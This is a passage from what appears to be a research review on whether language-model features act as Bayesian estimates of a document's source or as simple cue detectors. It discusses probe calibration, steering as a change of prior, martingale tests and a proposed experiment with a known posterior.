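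A new transformer with 110 million parameters was trained only on the text. A linear map from its best layer to the exact posterior had an R² of 0.49. The direction that the map scored highest was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact posterior and 12.5% for guessing.

A model trained on unsteered text from Gemma had a low R² on the same documents, so a linear probe could not recover the posterior well from the words alone. A third model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41. Jerpelea attributes the difference between this and the first model's 0.49 to the first model having learned the ring.

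The part of each document before the first switch is most like a document with a fixed source. The two steered models did equally well there, as expected, because knowing the ring doesn't help until the direction changes. But this comparison doesn't distinguish estimates from detectors, because eight detectors that each responded to the typical effects of one direction would also work equally well in both models. A token-by-token plot of the recovered probabilities against the exact ones before the first switch would be more informative.

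*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests a large pretrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, on artificial sequences. As the model read a sequence from one of 40 HMMs, linear probes recovered the belief state from its residual stream. A probe trained on one HMM worked well for similar HMMs and badly for different ones, so the probe wasn't just reading a general summary of recent tokens. The model had to infer the HMM from the sequence, much as it would have to infer a document's source from the text. But the probes recovered the changing belief state within a given HMM, not the probability of each HMM.

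### What may not carry over to natural text

The synthetic processes have very few hidden causes. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens, and none had a fixed source. The belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. The small experiments don't show what the model would discard.

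A model could compress the posterior by storing separate beliefs for separate properties. With 5 languages, 10 genres and 20 topics, a full posterior over the 1,000 combinations needs 999 numbers, but three separate posteriors need 32. According to Jerpelea, a 2026 follow-up by Shai and colleagues found separate beliefs in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream when several HMMs generated the data together. Separate posteriors lose information if the properties are correlated, as genre and topic are. A model that used them could treat a music review correctly on average but misjudge unusual combinations.

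Many of the arguments also assume a model that predicts almost perfectly. Small transformers can come close after long training on a simple process, but in natural text, learning to estimate the source slightly better competes with everything else a model could learn. On tasks like the rotation test, Dalal and colleagues found that frontier language models moved in the right direction but had a calibration gap about 55 times that of the purpose-trained transformer. They consider this figure rough because they had few samples and could obtain only the five most probable tokens from the large models.

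Long training on one process also matters for the prior, because a small transformer encounters each source often enough to learn its frequency and its typical tokens. A model trained on web text could plausibly learn these for French or Wikipedia, but not for a small blog. The failure on unseen concepts in GINC suggests that inference may break down for sources that were rare in training. Qwen's results on unfamiliar HMMs are more encouraging, though pretraining on a wide range of text may have taught it more general methods than GINC's five concepts could.

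Researchers could run the earlier proposed test of the prior on a few fixed synthetic sources, by training two models on different shares of each source and comparing them. The models would have different internal directions, so the researchers would have to align them using later tokens, where the evidence is strong and the prior has little effect on the forecast.

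## Whether the features are posterior estimates or detectors

Researchers have compared a model's internal variables with an exact posterior only where they generated the text themselves. There is much less evidence from natural text. The table compares the ten cases with the five marks of a posterior estimate. "Size not tested" means that researchers changed or removed the feature and saw an effect, but didn't compare the size of the effect with the mixture formula.

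| Finding | Accumulates evidence | Starts from the prior | Weighs rival causes | Calibrated | Shifts the forecast by the right amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia neurons for French, Go and patents | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | Ablation raises loss; size not tested |
| German neuron that enables later n-gram neurons | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | Ablation hurts German words; size not tested |
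| British English neuron in GPT-2 Small | not tested | not tested | American cues lower its input | not tested | not tested |
| Script and encoding features in a one-layer model | not tested | not tested | Indirect hint from hexadecimal strings | More often right at high activations | Raises Arabic tokens; size not tested |
| Language features in Llama and Gemma | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | Steering works; size not tested |
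| Genre probes and slang features | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | Steering changes tone; size not tested |
| Source cues in Olmo and SmolLM3 | Jumps at a cue; lasts only in some texts | Accuracy only, with a confound | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Slow dictionary features | Signal lasts; growth not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Topic mixtures in hidden states | Probes improve through a text | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
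| Belief states in small transformers | Yes | Forecasts match | Yes | Close to the exact posterior | Forecasts match; activations not changed |

Of the 50 entries, 33 are "not tested". Most of these researchers were looking for features or asking whether a model uses them, and neither task requires checking whether a feature behaves like a probability. The prior is the largest gap, because none of the work on natural text compared the same feature in models trained on different proportions of a given kind of text, such as French.

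### The case for detectors

Simple detectors can explain much of the evidence. The French neuron fires on French names in text written in other languages, the slang feature is almost always off on literal uses of the same words, and in ordinary web text Olmo's resemblance to reasoning traces fades within eight tokens of an "Okay". A network of cue detectors, with attention heads that carry recent cues forward, would produce all of these results. It would also produce signals that last for hundreds of tokens, because documents keep repeating their cues.

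A network that used a switch for German instead of computing a posterior over languages would predict almost as well. Suppose its loss were 0.2 nats per token higher over the first 20 tokens of a 2,000-token document, while the language is still uncertain, and no higher after that. Its average loss over the document would rise by only 0.002 nats per token.

However, the response to French names also fits a neuron that estimates the language of the next few words. Nobody has rigorously tested the detector hypothesis on natural text either, for example with words that are valid French but more common in Spanish. Researchers could run that test on any model that has features for both languages.

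### The case for estimates

The best argument that the features are posterior estimates is that when researchers know the exact posterior, they tend to find it inside the model, and changing it changes the model's predictions in line with the mixture formula. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that each came from one of a few fixed sources. In one experiment, each source was a die with its own bias. A fixed source is more like a document's language or genre than a hidden state that can change at every token is.

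For each source, they took the average hidden state late in its sequences and subtracted the average over all sources. This gave one vector per source. They then described each hidden state as a blend:

hidden state ≈ overall average + sum over sources of β × source vector + vector for the current token

The weights β can't be negative and must sum to one. If the hidden state contains the posterior, each weight should equal the posterior probability of its source. In experiments with three sources, the weights followed the exact posterior closely as the sequences got longer. The experiments used dice, linear regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends on the one before).

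Yan and colleagues then replaced the weights with random ones and compared the model's output with the mixture forecast for the new weights. The KL divergence was 0.03 for dice and 0.06 for Markov chains, compared with 0.11 and 0.23 without the change. When they assigned the vectors to the wrong sources, the divergence was 0.14 to 0.20, so the model wasn't just responding to any movement among these vectors. This is the missing intervention in the last row of the table.

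Pretrained models pass a similar test on artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, which covers six models and 40 hidden Markov models, the best probes explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief state across all combinations. The researchers also changed the activations at the last ten tokens to encode a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this moved the forecast to roughly what the new belief implied, with about the same error as the unmodified model usually has. Encoding a randomly chosen belief instead did not produce the target forecast.

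These sequences were 20,000 letters long, and the probes used only positions after the first 15,000. The experiments also used only processes that the models could predict well. The results therefore show how a model tracks a changing state once it has learned the process, but little about the first 100 tokens of a document. The paper adds that the output may have changed only because part of the belief representation encodes the next forecast.

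Several findings in natural text suggest that the features respond to evidence by degree. The Arabic feature is more often right when it is more active, American words lower the input to the British neuron, and adding the Italian features damages predictions on French more than on English. Yan and colleagues also found a graded response when they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95, but they had no exact posterior to compare this with, so the weight may have risen too early or too late.

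### A posterior spread over many parts

A model could estimate the posterior without any single feature doing so. This would explain why ablating one neuron in the largest Pythia model had so little effect, and why one base64 feature split into three that depend on the current token. It would also fit Shai and colleagues' finding that, for one process, the belief state appeared only when they combined all layers. A neuron that looks like a detector might then be one of many contributors to an estimate.

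In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this even for a single quantity. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B with long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the hidden states moved along a curve rather than a straight line. A probe that separated a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked on nearby means but got worse further along the curve.

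The curve also affected steering. When the researchers moved the hidden state in a straight line from "300" halfway to "700", the model predicted numbers around 500, but with too wide a spread. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to the target. If the model also represents the strength of evidence for French along a curve, one feature might respond to weak evidence and another to strong evidence, and neither would be proportional to the log-odds over the whole range.

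A preliminary result from Anthropic suggests that evidence might also affect which features are active. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared English paragraphs with their French translations. They counted the features active in both versions and divided by the number active in either. This overlap was usually higher for the last sentences than for the first. For unrelated English and French text, it was usually lower for the last sentences. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model builds a richer understanding as it reads.

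The result concerns shared meaning, not language identity, and the researchers ask readers to treat it like early findings a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. They didn't examine priors, calibration or the strength of individual features. A more detailed record of the topic would also make translations more alike and unrelated texts less alike, even if it contained no probabilities.

Cagnetta and Christensen's results suggested that a model may handle familiar and new sources differently, and Yan and colleagues found a sign of this in the hidden states. Transformers they trained on many sources developed a separate set of directions for sources absent from training, nearly perpendicular to the source vectors. Removing the source vectors' directions erased at least 84% of what the model gained from context on common sources, but at most 13% on new ones. Removing the second set erased 85%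 to nearly 100% of the gain on new sources and at most 4% on common ones. A search based on well-known languages or websites could therefore miss the directions a model uses for a small blog.

This reading is hard to disprove. A regression can combine a thousand word detectors into a good estimate of the probability that the text is French, even if the model never combines them itself. To count as evidence, the combination should be found without fitting to the posterior, and changing it should change the forecast correctly. The source vectors meet both conditions because Yan and colleagues calculated them from average hidden states.

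### Why a calibrated probe proves little

Logistic regression, the usual method for probes, predicts

log-odds of the label = w × activation + b

where training chooses w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. This pushes the predicted probabilities towards the frequencies in the labelled data, whatever the activation represents.

A pure detector might be on for 90% of French passages and 10% of English ones. If half the labelled passages are French, the probe learns to output 0.90 when the detector is on and 0.10 when it is off. These are the correct probabilities that a passage is French, so the probe is perfectly calibrated even though the feature is only a switch. The probe's parameters w and b encode all the information about frequencies.

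Calibration is even less informative when researchers adjust a probe's outputs in a second step. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, then trained linear probes to predict the ratings from its hidden states. They calibrated the probes with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never goes down. This is reasonable for predicting the ratings, but the calibration comes from the regression. The ratings also aren't quite probabilities, since a 5 out of 10 for happiness may mean that the story is mildly happy, not that the model is unsure.

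Probes that output a whole distribution also can't show whether the model uses that distribution. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studies models that infer a user's preferences over several rounds of choosing flights. It uses probes to recover the belief before and after the last round, and the resulting choice. The paper acknowledges that these probes can't show whether the belief has any causal role in the model's predictions.

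### Controls for probes

A useful check is to keep the probe fixed and change the base rate. In the detector example, suppose French drops to 5% of the passages. The probe still outputs 0.90 when the detector is on, but only 32% of those passages are French. However, a probe on a true posterior would also fail this check if the researcher changed the base rate just by removing French passages from the test set, because the language model's input for each remaining passage would be the same.

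The model must therefore be able to learn the new rate, for example through further training on the new mix. If the frozen probe's outputs are then calibrated at the new rate, the new prior must come from the model, because w and b have not changed. None of the probe studies in the table ran this test.

Several of the studies used an untrained copy of the model as the control for their probes. A classifier trained on word counts from the same stretch of text, with the same labels, is a stronger control, and it should be standard in studies of genre and topic. It would identify the language almost perfectly after a few sentences, so for language the comparison is useful only on short or ambiguous passages.

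*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a weaker control, shuffling the labels, much as Shai and colleagues did. Activations that encode only the last few tokens would pass this control if those tokens partly determine the belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports that, for most types of process, probes scored surprisingly well even on sequences with no structure longer than two tokens.

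Researchers can also recover a model's implied posterior without a probe. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer on sequences of ones and zeros, where each sequence had its own probability of a one. They had the model continue the same opening many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares approximates the model's posterior. For an opening with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the distribution closely matched the exact posterior, and with no opening it matched the prior.

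To test whether a feature estimates the probability that a document is French, researchers could have a language model continue an ambiguous opening 1,000 times and count the French continuations. If 610 are French, the model's implied probability of French is about 0.61. Researchers could then check whether the feature's value on the opening predicts this share across many openings. Even if it does, the feature may not cause the model to continue in French at that rate, because the continuations depend on the whole model.

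### Steering as a change of prior

The 2025 theory by Bigelow and colleagues makes exact predictions about steering and context together. They asked models whether they would say a given statement, after a series of example answers from a certain persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. For half the statements the persona would answer yes, and for the other half no, so a general push towards "yes" would not help. With N examples and a steering vector of strength m, they predicted

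log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. If the examples were independent evidence and the model gave them full weight, α would be zero.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5 (invented figures). The persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, so small changes in steering can make the behaviour appear much earlier.

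The formula fits well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. The predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and they report that it describes these averages better than it describes the raw data.

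But the fit doesn't show that steering actually changes a prior. Adding 2 to the log-odds has the same effect whether it comes from the prior or from extra evidence. The theory attributes the added amount to the prior because it is the same for every prompt, but a fixed boost to the right answers would also be the same for every prompt. With only two possible answers, the mixture formula doesn't distinguish a change in the prior from such a boost. If the persona always gives one answer and its opposite always gives the other, the log-odds of the answer equal the log-odds of the persona.

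Ordinary text would distinguish the two possibilities, because only a fixed boost would lower the probability of tokens that French and English share, as the Arabic feature lowered the probability of the full stop.

The theory also has limited scope. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the effect broke down when the vector was too strong. In some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent beliefs nonlinearly, or that the method for finding steering vectors failed.

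### The martingale test

An observer who uses Bayes' rule can't expect the next word to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If they expected to give a higher probability to the document being in French after reading that word, they should raise the probability now. Their probability is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value.

Suppose French has a probability of 0.05, and the next token is "est" with probability 0.04 in French and 0.001 in English, as before. "Est" appears about 0.3% of the time and raises the probability of French to 0.68. Any other token lowers it, on average, to 0.048. The average of these two results, weighted by how often they happen, is exactly 0.05. A detector that rises at "est" and otherwise stays at 0.05 would fail this test, because its average change is upward.

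Falck, Wang and Holmes applied this idea to the forecasts of Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They used data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of a biased coin. Here the forecast for the next flip should equal the average forecast for a later flip, taken over the flips the model generates in between.

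After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple medical task written in words. Uncertainty also fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as the data grew, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few observations. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that these models learn from context in a Bayesian way.

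The conclusion Falck and colleagues draw seems too strong as a general claim about language models. Small errors build up when a model reads its own output. If it had a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it would go wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and limited the length of the runs for this reason. A model could also use Bayes' rule but assign some probability to the coin changing over time, which is sensible for most sequences on the internet. It would then fail the test because its predictions would depend on the order of the flips.

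Later work is more favourable to approximate inference. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that transformers give different forecasts when the same examples come in a different order, which an exact posterior would not. But the forecasts were closer to Bayesian ones than to forecasts that copied the observed frequencies, and the difference was largest when there was little data. After a single coin toss that lands heads, for example, copying the frequencies would predict heads with certainty. *Position* (2025) examines networks trained to predict data from a known prior. Their forecasts became slightly too narrow over the first few generated steps, then stabilised.

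All of these tests concern forecasts, but the idea could work better for features. The posterior for a document's language is a martingale even when word order matters, which removes the objection about changing coins. *Martingale Score* (2025), which studies how models revise their opinions while reasoning, has a simple version of the test:

change in belief = constant + slope × current belief + error

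If a feature is a posterior estimate, its average change should be zero, and so should the slope relating its next change to its current value. For a French feature, researchers would convert its value to a probability using one set of documents, then measure the slope on others. A detector that jumps at French words and fades between them should have a negative slope, because high values tend to come just before a fall. The text must come from the model itself or from a source it predicts very well, since real text can surprise even an observer that updates its estimates correctly if its model of the text is wrong.

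### An experiment with a known posterior

An experiment could combine these tests by extending Jerpelea's method of planting a variable in natural-looking text. Researchers would generate some documents by steering an existing language model along direction X throughout, and others by steering it along direction Y. Running both steered models on a document gives the exact likelihood ratio of every token, and so the exact posterior. They could set the steering strength so that each token in an X document adds 0.05 on average to the log-odds of X.

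They would then train a new transformer on an even mix of unlabeled X and Y documents. They would train one copy further on a mix with 5% X, and another on the even mix as a control for the extra training. The table shows the exact log-odds for X when the evidence in an X document is average, with the probability in brackets.

| Tokens read | Even mix | 5% X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0.50) | −2.94 (0.05) |
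| 20 | 1.0 (0.73) | −1.94 (0.13) |
| 60 | 3.0 (0.95) | 0.06 (0.51) |
| 100 | 5.0 (0.99) | 2.06 (0.89) |
| 200 | 10.0 (1.00) | 7.06 (1.00) |

Real documents would vary widely around these averages. If the differences between the sources are small and spread over many tokens, the log-odds after 100 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 3 among X documents. Researchers could therefore compare documents of the same length but with different amounts of evidence to distinguish a feature that follows evidence from one that follows position.

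Researchers would first check that the transformer's forecasts come close to the exact mixture, since a model that hasn't learned to tell the sources apart is no use for studying how models represent them. Only after that would they train a dictionary and look for a feature that separates X from Y. They should measure the feature by projecting the hidden state onto its direction, because the thresholded activation loses low values.

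They would set the feature's scale and offset once, using 20-token openings in the evenly trained model, so that its slope against the exact log-odds is 1. They would then keep both fixed. The next table compares the expected behavior of an estimate with that of a detector that adds up evidence from only the last 20 tokens.

| Measurement | Estimate | Detector with a 20-token memory |
|---|---|---|
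| Slope against log-odds at 20 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 100 tokens | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slope at 200 tokens | 1 | 0.1 |
| Change in value after training on 5% X | −2.94 | 0 |

An attention average over the whole text would have the same falling slopes as the detector. But at any given length it would still correlate perfectly with the log-odds, while the detector's correlation among X documents would drop to about 0.45 at 100 tokens. If the feature encodes the probability instead of the log-odds, like the weights Yan and colleagues found, researchers should fit it to the exact probability and check whether that slope is constant.

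Adding a third source, Z, would test whether the feature's activation depends on all the possible sources. Suppose X, Y and Z are equally probable before the next token, which is twice as probable in X as in Y and five times as probable in Z as in Y. The token should lower the probability of X from 0.33 to 0.25, but it would raise the activation of a detector that only distinguishes X from Y.

For the intervention, researchers would raise the feature by 2.94 in the copy trained on 5% X and measure the forecast for a word with probability 0.20 in X and 0.05 in Y. After 20 tokens, the log-odds should rise from −1.94 to 1.00, and the mixture formula predicts that the word's probability will rise from 0.07 to 0.16. After 200 tokens, the document is already almost certainly X, so the same increase should leave the word's probability at 0.20. A feature that only raises the word's score, by enough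 to produce the early rise, would take the probability from 0.20 to 0.39.

That last comparison may be the most useful result in the experiment, because it doesn't depend on how well any probe fits. A word that is equally probable in X and Y should also keep its probability at both lengths. Pushing the same distance in random directions would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the output.

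If single features failed, researchers could repeat the tests on the difference between the average hidden states for X and Y, and on small groups of features chosen before looking at the posterior. If a group passed but its members failed individually, that would be good evidence for an estimate spread across several features. If only a probe fitted to the exact posterior passed the slope test, and shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction did not change the forecast correctly, the probe would probably be computing the posterior itself.
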